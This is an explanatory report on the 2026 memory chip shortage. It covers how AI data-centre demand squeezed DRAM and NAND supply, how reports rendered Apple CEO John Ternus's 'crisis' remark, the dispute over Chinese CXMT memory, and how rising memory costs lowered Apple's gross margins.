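# Apple CEO John Ternus on the memory chip shortage, October 2026

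## Why are memory chips scarce, and why does that affect Apple?

Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, called the shortage of memory chips a crisis and said that Apple had to keep every supply option open, in an interview published on October 15, 2026 (TIME's *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple*, 2026). Five days later, one news report on the interview used the phrase "serious crisis" in its headline (Kitson's *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a "serious crisis"*, 2026).

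The memory chip shortage took hold in late 2025, when companies building data centres for AI began to buy memory faster than the world's few memory makers could produce it. During 2026, the shortage pushed up the prices of laptops, phones and game consoles. Apple designs its own processors but buys all its memory chips from outside companies, which also sell to the data centres.

### What the chips do

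Phones and computers need two kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is the working memory, which holds whatever the processor is using. It stores data as tiny electric charges that leak away within a fraction of a second unless the chip keeps refreshing them, so its contents vanish when the power goes off. NAND flash is the storage for photos, apps and the operating system. It traps charge behind an insulating layer, where the charge stays for years, so it keeps data while the device is off. NAND flash is much slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, which is why a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM may have 256 gigabytes of NAND flash.

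DRAM comes in several types that share the same basic memory cell. DDR5 is the current standard for servers and desktop computers. Phones, tablets and many laptops use LPDDR, which runs at a lower voltage to save battery power. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of eight or more thinned DRAM chips connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor. A processor running a large language model must reread much of the model's data for each new word, and ordinary memory modules cannot deliver that data fast enough. The industry calls all DRAM other than HBM "conventional DRAM".

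iPhones and Macs contain LPDDR and NAND flash, but no HBM. In Macs, Apple puts the LPDDR in the same package as the processor, so buyers cannot add more later. High demand for HBM can leave Apple short of LPDDR because both are types of DRAM made from the same silicon wafers.

### From the data centre to the iPhone

A memory factory can process a limited number of wafers a month, and the maker decides how to divide them among HBM, DDR5 and LPDDR. Fortune (2026) explained in May that the total is fixed in the short run and that the three big makers have moved capacity to HBM, their most profitable product, leaving less for everything else. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral in January described the same shift at Samsung, which had put its server customers first in the last quarter of 2025 and planned to keep raising the share of AI products in its output.

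Apple is competing for memory with cloud companies that have enormous budgets. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited by Fortune, estimated that servers account for 60% to 70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the AI boom. The market research firm TrendForce expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. In TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory accounts for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If these forecasts are right, the companies' spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while their other capital spending would fall by about a tenth. That may not happen, but the forecasts give an idea of how much more these companies may be willing to pay before they cut their orders.

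HBM also takes up a larger share of wafers than its share of memory bits. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron said HBM needs three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same amount of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. This is partly because HBM's vertical wires and very wide data connection take up room on each chip. Stacking adds losses too, since one bad chip can spoil a whole stack.

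Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers a month, all for ordinary DRAM, and a customer orders HBM holding a tenth as many bits as the factory produces in a month. At the three-to-one ratio, the order takes 30,000 wafers, whereas the same number of bits of ordinary DRAM would take 10,000. That leaves 70,000 wafers for ordinary DRAM, so its output falls by 30%. Counting the HBM, the factory's total output of bits falls by 20%. The ratio compares HBM with DDR5, but LPDDR is close enough to DDR5 in density for the example to hold roughly for phone memory too.

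By the autumn of 2026, though, HBM was no longer the main cause of the shortage. The research firm Counterpoint found that HBM revenue had nearly doubled in a year, but its share of the DRAM market had shrunk because revenue from conventional DRAM grew much faster. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's figures, revenue rose by 500% for DDR and almost 400% for LPDDR. Counterpoint attributes this growth to agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and using software tools. Much of that work happens on ordinary server processors, which need conventional DRAM. Cloud operators used to install about four AI processors for each ordinary one. The ratio is now two to one, and Counterpoint sees it moving towards one to one.

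Prices also suggest that HBM no longer clearly out-earns server DRAM. TrendForce put HBM4, the newest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Dividing by three to account for the extra silicon gives the equivalent of $1.00 to $1.83 per gigabit of ordinary DRAM. The average across all DRAM had already reached $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026. This arithmetic is rough and compares revenue rather than profit. Which of the two earns more hardly matters to Apple, because data centres buy both.

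Data centres have also started to buy the type of low-power memory that Apple uses. Fortune reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, announced in October 2025 that it would use LPDDR5 with some of its AI processors by the end of 2026. Nvidia's Vera server processors use low-power memory too. Counterpoint estimated that each Vera uses 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as the previous generation. That is as much memory as 125 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

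The supply left for phones is therefore small, and it has stayed small even as phone makers cut production. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's October survey, wrote that smartphone output was shrinking because of the cost of memory, but mobile DRAM allocations were still tight because memory makers kept moving capacity to servers. In an ordinary downturn, weaker demand from phone makers would have eased the market, but this time demand from data centres made up for it.

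Demand for the large solid-state drives that data centres install is straining the supply of NAND flash, which is made on separate production lines from HBM and so does not lose wafers to it directly. In Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), TrendForce expected demand for these drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026. Makers had already committed most of the additional supply, and TrendForce forecast that NAND flash contract prices would rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter. Apple therefore faces higher prices for both kinds of memory in an iPhone.

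Deutsche Bank analysts wrote that the "production of memory chips is becoming a zero-sum game," in a report quoted in June by Oreskovic (2026) in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn't dodge the memory chip*. They explained that each wafer used to make HBM for an AI server is unavailable for phones, PCs and vehicles. They added that the shortage would spread well beyond AI and raise costs for consumers, and that memory had therefore gone from a plain commodity to a product that matters to the whole economy.

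"Zero-sum" describes the supply of wafers over a year or two almost exactly. It is a little too strong for the number of bits, because makers can fit more memory on each wafer as they move to finer production processes. It does not describe the money, because memory makers have gained far more from the shortage than they could have earned by filling everyone's orders at the old prices.

### Few suppliers and slow factories

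Apple has few DRAM suppliers to choose from. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix earned 38% and 29% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the American company Micron earned 21%, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, earned 9%, according to Counterpoint. TrendForce's figures for the top three, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), are within half a percentage point of these. CXMT's share nearly doubled from 5% a year earlier, though it was down from 10% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint data in a Korean news report, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026).

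These are shares of revenue, so they overstate how much memory a maker produces if it sells a lot of expensive HBM, but they still show how few suppliers buyers can choose from. If a buyer rules out CXMT, as American politicians want Apple to do, the three leaders hold about 97% of the remaining market. Most of the rest belongs to small Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond, which make older generations of memory. They have benefited from demand that the leaders leave unmet (Nanya's revenue rose by 60% in a single quarter), but they can't replace the makers of the fast LPDDR in a new iPhone.

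High prices normally bring more supply, but memory chip makers are slow to add it because a new factory takes two to three years to build and bring into operation, as Oreskovic noted. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, estimated in an interview in CEOInterviews' *Sanjay Mehrotra on memory supply shortage* that it takes three or four years to go from breaking ground to the first finished wafers, and longer to reach full production. Most of the delay comes from the clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines. Mehrotra expected the first wafers from Micron's new Idaho factory by mid-2027, according to the Miami Herald, but most of the increase in production only in 2028. A second Idaho factory is due at the end of 2028.

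Memory makers have also been reluctant to add capacity. Reuters reported in January that they had expanded aggressively after 2017 and suffered for it, and Samsung said then that its expansion would remain limited in both 2026 and 2027. This caution makes sense for them, because a factory ordered at the top of a boom may open during a glut, and shortages are very profitable in the meantime. Even CXMT, which is not the technical leader, reported a gross margin of 89.5% for the third quarter of 2026, meaning its direct costs were little more than a tenth of its revenue.

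Forecasts differ on how much memory will reach the market in the coming months. TrendForce expected shipments, measured in bits, to grow in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity and moved to finer processes. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited unnamed industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to fall by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Both can be right only if Han's sources meant the memory left over for buyers without long-term agreements. For total output to fall that much, makers would have to idle factories, which they have no reason to do at these prices.

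### How the squeeze reaches a large buyer

A company like Apple buys most of its memory under contract rather than on the spot market, where prices change daily. Large buyers typically agree a price with each maker for a quarter at a time, and some also sign multi-year agreements that keep the price within a set range. A jump in market prices therefore reaches them late. The next quarterly contract includes part of the increase, a price ceiling may block another part, and the chips already in stock were bought at the old price.

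Long-term agreements and cheap stock protect buyers only temporarily. TrendForce estimated that price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the volume customers were buying in late 2026. Smartphone makers had used up their cheap stock by the fourth quarter, 蘇 reported.

Contract prices rose most steeply in the first half of 2026. In February, HP's finance chief told investors that memory prices were roughly doubling from one quarter to the next. Figures for the later quarters come from TrendForce's own survey of conventional DRAM and from press reports that TrendForce passed on in October, which appear in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

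| Period | Change in DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | roughly doubled | HP, in Oreskovic |
| April to June 2026 | about +80% | press reports, in 东方财富网 |
| July to September 2026 | +13% to 18% | TrendForce estimate, in Evertiq |
| July to September 2026 | about +40% | press reports, in 东方财富网 |
| October to December 2026 | +10% to 15% | TrendForce forecast, in Evertiq |
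| October to December 2026 | about +20% | press reports, in 东方财富网 |

The two sets of figures differ widely for the third quarter, and TrendForce's own estimate fits the market as a whole better. Total DRAM revenue rose 24.5%. If the average price had risen 40%, makers would have had to ship about 11% less memory than in the previous quarter, and there is no sign that they did. The higher figure may well be right for particular sellers or products. SK Hynix, for example, increased its DRAM revenue by 43%.

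DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to Counterpoint data reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If that 4% is also a year-over-year figure, the average price per bit rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. This average includes HBM and spot sales, so it is not a pure contract price. Another 10% to 15% increase in the fourth quarter would bring it to about five times the third-quarter 2025 level.

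Price growth is therefore slowing from a very high level, partly because some customers can hardly pay more. TrendForce said two things were restraining prices in the fourth quarter. Long-term agreements set ceilings, and makers of PCs and phones were nearing the limit of the memory costs they could absorb. It named no such limit for the cloud companies, which had signed multi-year agreements and then placed additional orders. Jeongku Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint, said customers had moved from haggling over price to competing for supply. That takes away much of Apple's former advantage, because sellers discount very large orders only when they are short of buyers.

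Apple's statements to investors show the delay. In January 2026 Tim Cook, then chief executive, said that the memory shortage had had "minimal impact" on the quarter that ended in December, and that he expected more of an effect in the next one. By then Samsung had been putting server customers first for a full quarter. The lag also means that a buyer's costs can keep rising for some time after the market price has levelled off, as old stock and older contracts run out.

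## What did Ternus say, and on what occasion?

John Ternus called the memory chip shortage a crisis in a remark TIME published six weeks after he became Apple's chief executive. Nine months earlier, his predecessor, Tim Cook, had told investors that memory had barely affected Apple's results. Ternus took over on September 1, 2026, after running hardware engineering as a senior vice president, according to MacRumors' *Apple CEO John Ternus Featured on TIME Magazine Cover* (2026). Cook stayed on as executive chair.

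Ternus gave an interview about Apple's 50th anniversary shortly before the company named him as Cook's successor. The journalist's account in Tom's Guide, *I interviewed John Ternus right before he was named Apple’s next CEO*, describes him as "down to earth and even-keeled". In an interview with TIME, Ternus recalled that his father bought an Apple II, one of the company's first computers, when Ternus was eight. In 2011 he and five other Apple engineers applied for a patent on folding devices, 15 years before the company sold one. Both details appear in iMagazine's *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026), a Polish account of the TIME interview.

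In *John Ternus e l'iPhone Duo sulla copertina e nell'intervista di TIME*, an Italian report, Notarianni (2026) wrote that TIME contrasted Ternus, who came up through product design, with Steve Jobs, the visionary, and Cook, the manager of a huge industrial operation. A memory shortage is the kind of problem Cook spent his career on. According to iMagazine, Ternus had spent most of his first weeks as CEO on design and was in the studio several days a week with the teams that shape Apple's devices and software.

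### The TIME interview

Andrew R. Chow interviewed Ternus for the cover story of TIME's Best Inventions of 2026, an annual list of 300 products and ideas. The list included the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, and Ternus held one on the cover. TIME put the article online on the morning of October 15, New York time. Pre-orders for the phone opened the next day, according to iMagazine. MacRumors reported that the print issue was due on October 26.

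The occasion was a product launch, and memory was a side topic. Chow's article is a profile that also quotes other Apple executives, including the marketing chief, Greg Joswiak. Much of it is about how Apple built the Duo. Richard Dinh, Apple's vice president of product design, recalled asking whether his team should settle for a screen surface close to what competitors used. Ternus told him he would know when it was right.

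According to Notarianni, Chow and Ternus talked at the Apple Store on Fifth Avenue in New York. He gives that setting for Ternus's comments on AI and physical devices, but magazine profiles often draw on more than one conversation, so the exchange about memory may have happened elsewhere. The date is also uncertain. Ternus was at the same store on September 18 to present the iPhone 18 Pro, according to a photo caption in NewsTomato's *애플 CEO “메모리 위기”…중국산 사용 가능성 열어둬* (2026), a Korean report. If the interview took place that day, the remark was almost four weeks old when it was published, but none of these reports links the conversation to that visit.

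Chow also asked about Siri, whose new version runs on Google's Gemini models. Ternus answered that Apple does not try to make every part of a product itself and puts its effort where it can make a real difference. He thought Siri's advantage was the messages, emails and calendar entries already on people's phones. He also expected people to still need physical devices to take pictures and keep in touch, even if other companies built far more advanced AI.

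### The question about Chinese memory

Ternus made his remark on memory in reply to a question about national security. Chow had raised the concerns in Congress over Apple's testing of Chinese memory chips, according to another Korean report, *애플 터너스 "메모리 공급난은 위기…모든 선택지 검토* (박, 2026).

The dispute was then about three months old. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers* (2026), dated July 29, senators urged Apple to drop any plan to use memory from CXMT, which the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Apple was testing CXMT's chips in iPhones and MacBooks and wanted White House approval to use them in devices sold in China, according to iClarified's *Apple Tests CXMT Memory for iPhones and MacBooks Amid Supply Crunch* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said the administration opposed the plan, according to iClarified's *Commerce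 Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan* (2026).

NewsTomato has the fullest version of Ternus's reply, which is in Korean. In a translation back into English, he called the memory constraint "an absolute crisis" and said Apple's fundamental view was that all options had to be on the table.

The quoted words mention neither China nor CXMT, but Ternus was answering a question about Chinese memory, so NewsTomato's reporter reasonably took them to mean that Apple was considering it. The answer does not commit Apple to buying any. But lawmakers from both parties had asked Apple to pledge not to use Chinese memory, and by keeping all options open, Ternus in effect declined, at least for now.

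The senators worried that Apple would come to depend on a company with ties to China's military. Ternus replied that supply was desperately short, which didn't address that worry. A severe shortage may even make it more pressing, since a buyer with few alternatives becomes dependent more easily. Ternus used the word "crisis" while arguing for leaving an unpopular option open, so he had a reason to choose a strong word.

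Ternus added that he had met Trump administration officials. NewsTomato reported that the purpose was to make sure the two sides were solving the problem together, and its reporter took this to mean they were consulting about memory. Kitson treated the meetings as a separate, political topic and wrote that Ternus stays in contact with officials to preserve a cooperative relationship. The two accounts leave some doubt about whether "the problem" was the memory shortage or Apple's dealings with Washington more generally. Neither names the officials or reports a result, so the remark is evidence only that they met. The administration's last known position in these reports was Lutnick's opposition in August.

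NewsTomato wrote that Cook was reportedly trying to persuade the US government to accept Chinese memory in devices sold only in China. Asked about Cook's role, Ternus said Cook had great relationships, loved Apple and was helping wherever he could. Kitson said Ternus handles domestic matters and Cook handles diplomacy abroad. Memory does not fit that division neatly, because the supplier is Chinese and the permission has to come from Washington.

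### "Absolute", "clear" or "serious"?

The exact English wording of Ternus's answer about memory is uncertain because the reports translate or paraphrase it. English-language Apple sites focused more on his remark that earlier folding phones were "kind of cheap and crappy". *John Ternus Details iPhone Duo Development and Apple's AI Strategy in TIME* (Levytam, 2026) lists memory third among the interview's topics. Korean outlets put the memory remark in their headlines, probably because memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix produce, is one of South Korea's most important industries.

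| Report | Date | Description of the shortage | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levytam | October 15 | "growing pressure on memory supplies" | the site's summary |
| NewsTomato | October 16 | "absolute crisis" (절대적인 위기) | quotation, translated into Korean |
| 박 | October 16 | "clearly a crisis" (분명 위기) | quotation, translated into Korean |
| Kitson, headline | October 20 | "serious crisis" | in quotation marks, no source for the phrase |
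| Kitson, text | October 20 | a genuine crisis | paraphrase |

Ternus said "crisis," but the word before it is in doubt. Two Korean reporters independently attributed "crisis" to him within a day or so of publication, and Kitson also used the word.

"Serious" has the weakest support. It appears only in the headline of Kitson's story, and the first sentence uses "genuine" instead, without quotation marks. The story credits Business AM, a Belgian news site, so the phrase may have been translated out of English and back.

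The Korean versions suggest that Ternus said something like "absolutely a crisis". A translator could render that as either "an absolute crisis" or "clearly a crisis", and "a genuine crisis" would be a reasonable paraphrase. NewsTomato seems to follow the English more closely. It translates the English idiom word for word, with Ternus putting the options on top of a table, while 박 uses the smoother "put all options under review". Only TIME's own text or recording can confirm this reconstruction.

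The difference in wording matters a little. "Serious crisis" suggests that Ternus had weighed how bad the shortage was. "Absolutely a crisis" is mostly emphasis, and people often say "absolutely" to agree with a word someone else has just used. If Chow had asked whether the shortage was a crisis, Ternus would have been accepting the term rather than choosing it. The reports do not give Chow's question word for word, so we can't tell whether he did.

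In both Korean versions, Ternus also speaks of a "constraint" (제약). A company under a supply constraint can't get as many parts as it wants, however much it is willing to pay, which is a different problem from parts becoming expensive.

### Supply, costs and products

In the reported parts of the interview, Ternus addressed only the supply side of the memory problem. He called supply constrained and said Apple would consider every source. He gave no figure for the shortfall, named no supplier and did not say how long he expected the shortage to last.

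In the reports, Ternus says nothing about what memory costs Apple or whether customers would pay more. Readers of 박's article could easily think he did, because it lists Apple's price increases directly after his answer. That list comes from Reuters, and the article's comment about passing costs on to customers comes from Cook, who made it to the Wall Street Journal while he was still chief executive.

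The reports also don't show Ternus connecting memory to any product. He discussed the Duo's hinge and screen at length. Kitson mentioned delivery delays for the phone, but attributed them to strong demand and didn't credit the point to Ternus. These writers were all selecting from a long article, so they may have left out a passing comment on costs or products. But a plain statement that the shortage had changed Apple's plans would probably have made headlines, at least in South Korea.

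### His other interviews in October

TIME released a video version of the interview on October 20, with additional material on design. Charlton (2026), in *Apple CEO John Ternus Explains What Makes Good Product Design*, reports that Ternus explained in the video how Apple tells a useful design choice from one that merely attracts attention. His test was whether the choice improves the experience of using the device, which an animation can do just by being enjoyable.

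At the end of the month, Ternus gave a round of interviews to promote the new MacBook Pro. AppleInsider's *Ternus talks AI, Steve Jobs, and not looking to emulate business CEOs* (2026) lists AI, Jobs and his approach to running the company among the subjects. It does not list memory, but interviewers may still have asked about it at a laptop launch, since Macs use far more memory than phones.

His English words are better documented from Apple's earnings call, held at about the same time. On the call, Ternus warned about the cost of memory and called its pricing "unprecedented", as quoted in TechRadar's *'What we're seeing with memory pricing right now is unprecedented'*.

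## How much has memory raised Apple's costs?

Apple does not publish what it pays for memory, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, gives a rough measure. Excluding one-off tariff refunds, the margin fell from 49.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to about 46.9% in the third. That drop of 2.4 percentage points equals about $2.7 billion on third-quarter revenue of $114.5 billion. Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, blamed memory for most of the decline.

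Apple's financial year ends in September, so its "fourth quarter" is the three months to September. Naming each quarter by its last month avoids confusion with calendar quarters.

### From "minimal impact" to a "hundred-year flood"

Tim Cook told investors on January 29 that memory had had "minimal impact". Apple had just finished a record quarter. Revenue for the December quarter was $143.8 billion, up 16% from a year earlier, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). Apple forecast a gross margin of 48% to 49% for the March quarter.

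Apple beat that forecast with a 49.3% margin, even though it paid more for memory than in the December quarter. A company can pay more for one part and still widen its margin if it saves on other parts or sells more of its expensive models. The March margin is therefore a poor measure of how fast memory costs were rising.

On the next call, on April 30, Cook warned that Apple would pay significantly more for memory in the June quarter. In July he recalled the warning and said it had come true, according to the transcript in Snell's *One last time, this is Tim* (2026). The headline of *Apple Q1 2026* (2026), a report on the March quarter by the research firm TechInsights, mentions both the "memory cost warning" and record revenue of $111.2 billion.

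Apple's June results do not contradict Cook once tariff refunds are excluded. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $109.4 billion and a gross margin of 50.1%, higher than in March. About two points of that margin came from the refunds, which had nothing to do with what Apple's devices cost to make. Without them, the margin was 48.1%, which Parekh said was the midpoint of Apple's April guidance.

The refunds hid an even larger drop in the margin on devices. Apple reported a products margin of 40.1%, up from 38.7% in March, but the refunds added more than 2.5 points to that figure. Without them, the margin would have fallen to less than 37.6%.

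When J.P. Morgan analyst Samik Chatterjee asked how much of the pressure on margins came from exchange rates, Parekh said memory explained more than 100% of the 1.2-point fall from March to June. Memory alone would have lowered the margin further, but he said cheaper memory already in stock, lower prices for other components and a favourable mix of products offset part of the effect. On June-quarter revenue, 1.2 points is about $1.3 billion, so by Parekh's account the extra memory cost was larger than that.

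Cook made the "hundred-year flood" remark earlier on the same call, when Eric Woodring of Morgan Stanley asked about pricing. Apple had raised Mac and iPad prices a month before, and Woodring asked whether it was trying to protect its profit in dollars or its margin as a percentage. Cook said Apple had raised prices reluctantly because memory prices were rising exponentially, and that it weighs units, revenue and margin together without using a formula. Woodring also asked whether Apple would sign multi-year agreements with its suppliers, but Cook did not answer that question.

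Woodring's distinction matters for reading Apple's margins because a falling margin can overstate the profit a company has lost once it has started raising prices. Suppose a device costs $600 to make and sells for $1,000, a 40% margin. If memory adds $60 to the cost and Apple adds $60 to the price, Apple still earns $400 on each device, but its margin drops to 37.7%. To keep the margin at 40%, it would have to raise the price by $100.

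A hundred-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so the phrase describes how unusual the price rise was, not how long it would last. Cook expected market prices to keep rising after September and said this could increasingly affect Apple's business.

He also told Amit Daryanani of Evercore that the DRAM market has three main suppliers and that having more would help Apple get enough memory, though he was less sure it would lower the price. He said Apple was "evaluating all options". John Ternus told TIME much the same in October, repeating company policy, but his word "crisis" was stronger than what Cook had used on the July call.

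For the September quarter, Parekh forecast a margin of 47% to 48%, including about one point from tariff refunds. Without the refunds, the midpoint was 46.5%, another 1.6 points below June, and he again said memory costs accounted for more than the whole decline. Apple's shares fell as much as 8% in after-hours trading (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). The drop can't be attributed to memory alone, because Apple had also forecast slower sales growth than analysts expected and a shortage of advanced processors.

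| Quarter ending | Revenue | Apple's margin guidance | Reported gross margin | Without tariff refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $111.2 billion | 48% to 49% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| June 2026 | $109.4 billion | midpoint about 48% | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| September 2026 | $114.5 billion | 47% to 48%, including refunds | 47.9% | about 46.9% |
| December 2026 | $154 to $158 billion (forecast) | 45% to 46% | not yet reported | not yet reported |

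The December revenue range applies Apple's growth forecast of 7% to 10% to the previous year's $143.8 billion.

The products margin for the September quarter can be estimated from the company total. Services brought in $30.7 billion in the June quarter and set a new record in September, so $31.5 billion is a reasonable guess. If services kept June's margin of 75.6%, the products margin was about 37.4% with the refunds and 36% without them. On that estimate, the products margin fell by nearly three points in half a year. An error of one point in the services margin would change the products estimate by about 0.4 points, so the decline is more certain than its exact size.

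### Why the costs arrived late

Apple records the cost of a memory chip when it sells the device that contains it, which may be months after it bought the chip. Cook and Parekh spoke of "carry-in inventory", meaning stock Apple already held when a quarter began.

That older, cheaper stock delays the increase, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose half the phones sold each quarter contain memory bought that quarter, and the other half contain memory bought the quarter before.

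| Quarter | Price of new memory per phone | Average memory cost of phones sold | Increase in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | none |
| 2 | $100 | $75 | $25 |
| 3 | $130 | $115 | $40 |
| 4 | $145 | $137.50 | $22.50 |
| 5 | $145 | $145 | $7.50 |

The price of memory rises most in the second quarter, but the cost of the phones rises most in the third and is still rising in the fifth, when the price of memory has stopped changing.

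Memory contract prices across the industry rose fastest in the first half of 2026, but Apple's margin kept falling in the second half, and Apple expected it to fall further at the end of the year.

Cook said in July that the benefit from old stock would shrink after September. Ternus said much the same in November but still expected some benefit in the December quarter. Other smartphone makers had used up their cheap memory by then, according to TrendForce's October survey. Apple may have bought further ahead than its rivals. Its remaining stock may also have been cheap only compared with November prices, since any memory it bought in the summer already cost far more than it would have a year before.

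### The November 2 earnings call

Ternus led an earnings call for the first time on November 2, with Parekh and the chief operating officer, Sabih Khan. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the September quarter, up 12% and a record for a September quarter. Earnings per share rose 14% to $2.10, including five cents from tariff refunds. Revenue for the full financial year was $479 billion, Apple's highest ever.

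Apple's gross margin of 47.9% in the September quarter was near the top of its guidance but 2.2 points lower than in the June quarter. Part of that drop came from refunds, which added two points to June's margin but only one to September's. Excluding refunds, Parekh said, the margin fell by about a point between the two quarters, "primarily driven by higher memory costs" (Blake, 2026, *Apple Flags Holiday Margin Drop as Memory Pricing Turns Unprecedented*). This is weaker than his July statement that memory explained more than the whole decline, because it leaves room for other causes.

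The margin without refunds was 46.9%, also slightly above the 46.5% midpoint of Parekh's forecast. Higher prices boosted the quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026), and they probably account for some of the difference.

Ternus called memory pricing "unprecedented" and said it had "put pressure on our prices" (Herrera, 2026, *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*). He said Apple had paid more for memory in September than in June, though old stock and lower prices for some other parts had helped. He expected "even higher memory costs" in the December quarter, partly offset by the price increases Apple had already made, its remaining stock and savings on other components.

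For the holiday quarter, Parekh forecast a gross margin of 45% to 46% and revenue growth of 7% to 10%, which would make it Apple's biggest quarter ever. Together, the forecasts imply a gross profit of about $69 billion to $73 billion, up from about $55 billion in the September quarter despite the thinner margin. In most years, Apple earns far more in the holiday quarter than in the one before it.

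Parekh named memory first when explaining the forecast drop in margin, but he also named the cost of bringing Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, to more customers. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, therefore goes too far in attributing the drop entirely to memory prices. Apple counts Siri AI's cloud computing as a cost of services. It will also spread part of the revenue from each device sold with Siri AI over the device's life, as it already does for Maps and iCloud. Both lower the margin in the short term, but none of the accounts of the call gives the amount.

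The comparison is also affected by Christmas, when device sales jump while services revenue changes little. Devices earn about half the margin of services, so the company's margin tends to fall when they make up more of its sales. Larger volumes tend to raise the margin, because Apple can spread its fixed costs over more devices. The 1.4-point drop from September to the midpoint of the December forecast is therefore a less reliable measure of memory costs than the changes from March to September. Services made up about 28% of revenue in both March and June, and probably about the same in September, so the sales mix probably had little effect on those earlier changes.

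Parekh also gave two forecasts that had little to do with memory. He expected services revenue to grow by 8% to 9% and operating expenses to total between $20.4 billion and $20.8 billion. Analysts had expected services to grow by 10.7%, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Apple's shares fell after hours, which Herrera attributed to both the slowdown in services and the margin forecast.

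Ternus described Apple's price increases as only a partial answer to memory costs. Parekh said it was too early to tell how customers were reacting. Macs and iPads had been in short supply since their prices went up at the end of June, so sales figures could not show whether higher prices had put buyers off. The iPhone increase was only weeks old. In the published accounts of the call, neither man announced or ruled out another price rise.

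Ternus also said Apple's firm orders to manufacturers had grown by $33 billion between June and September. Snell read this as "a lot of bill inflation" caused by memory, while Blake described it as an effort to secure more chips and other parts. Blake's reading fits the numbers better. Apple's entire cost of sales in the September quarter was about $60 billion, and the fall in margin since March was worth less than $3 billion. Most of the $33 billion increase must therefore come from things other than higher memory prices, such as larger quantities, commitments that run further ahead and parts for the holiday season. Higher memory prices are probably part of it, but Ternus gave no breakdown in these accounts.

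Khan said Apple still could not make enough products to meet demand because there was "less flexibility in the supply chain" than usual. The processor shortage was easing as new production lines came into use, but he expected Macs and iPads to remain in short supply, probably through the holiday quarter. Snell said memory was one of the remaining problems.

Ternus said only that Apple saw the price of its memory purchases "continuing to increase" beyond the December quarter, and that the benefit of older stock would fade over time. A Tom's Hardware article quoted by Tsai reported this as an expectation that memory would become more expensive "into 2027", which is a fair reading because the next quarter starts in January. The published accounts of the call contain no figure for the increase and no date for its end, and Parekh's margin forecast ends in December.

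### Could memory reach 45% of an iPhone's parts cost?

Apple has disclosed its margins, the direction of its memory costs and the main reasons for the change. Figures for the cost of memory in a single iPhone come from outside the company. The most striking is an estimate that memory would rise from about 10% of the phone's parts cost to about 45%. It is uncertain where this estimate came from and which model and dates it refers to, but its arithmetic can still be checked.

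Take a phone with $400 of parts, an assumed figure, of which memory is $40 and everything else is $360. If the other parts stay at $360, memory must cost *m* dollars such that

*m* / (*m* + 360) = 0.45

which gives *m* = $295. Memory would cost about 7.4 times as much as before, and the parts as a whole would cost $655, an increase of 64%. The ratios are the same whatever the phone cost to begin with.

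Another reported figure is a fourfold rise in memory costs. That would take memory from $40 to $160 and the total to $520, making memory about 31% of the total.

| Case | Memory | All parts | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | $400 | 10% |
| Memory costs four times as much | $160 | $520 | 31% |
| Four times the price, and 50% more memory in the phone | $240 | $600 | 40% |
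| Memory costs 7.4 times as much | $295 | $655 | 45% |

One possible explanation for the gap between the two figures is that the phones differ. A new model often has more memory than the old one, and the table shows that going from 8 to 12 gigabytes of DRAM, with a similar increase in storage, would close most of the gap. The starting share also depends on the model. If memory was already 17% of the parts cost, as it might be in a version with a lot of storage, a fourfold rise would be enough to bring its share to 45%.

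The estimates may also differ because "memory" can mean DRAM alone or DRAM and NAND flash together, and their prices have not risen at the same rate. An analyst who used spot prices would get a different answer from one who used the contract prices a large buyer pays. Savings on other components can explain very little of the difference. With memory at $160, the cost of the other parts would have to fall from $360 to $196 for memory's share to reach 45%. Apple has mentioned savings on some components, but nothing close to a 46% cut across the rest of the phone.

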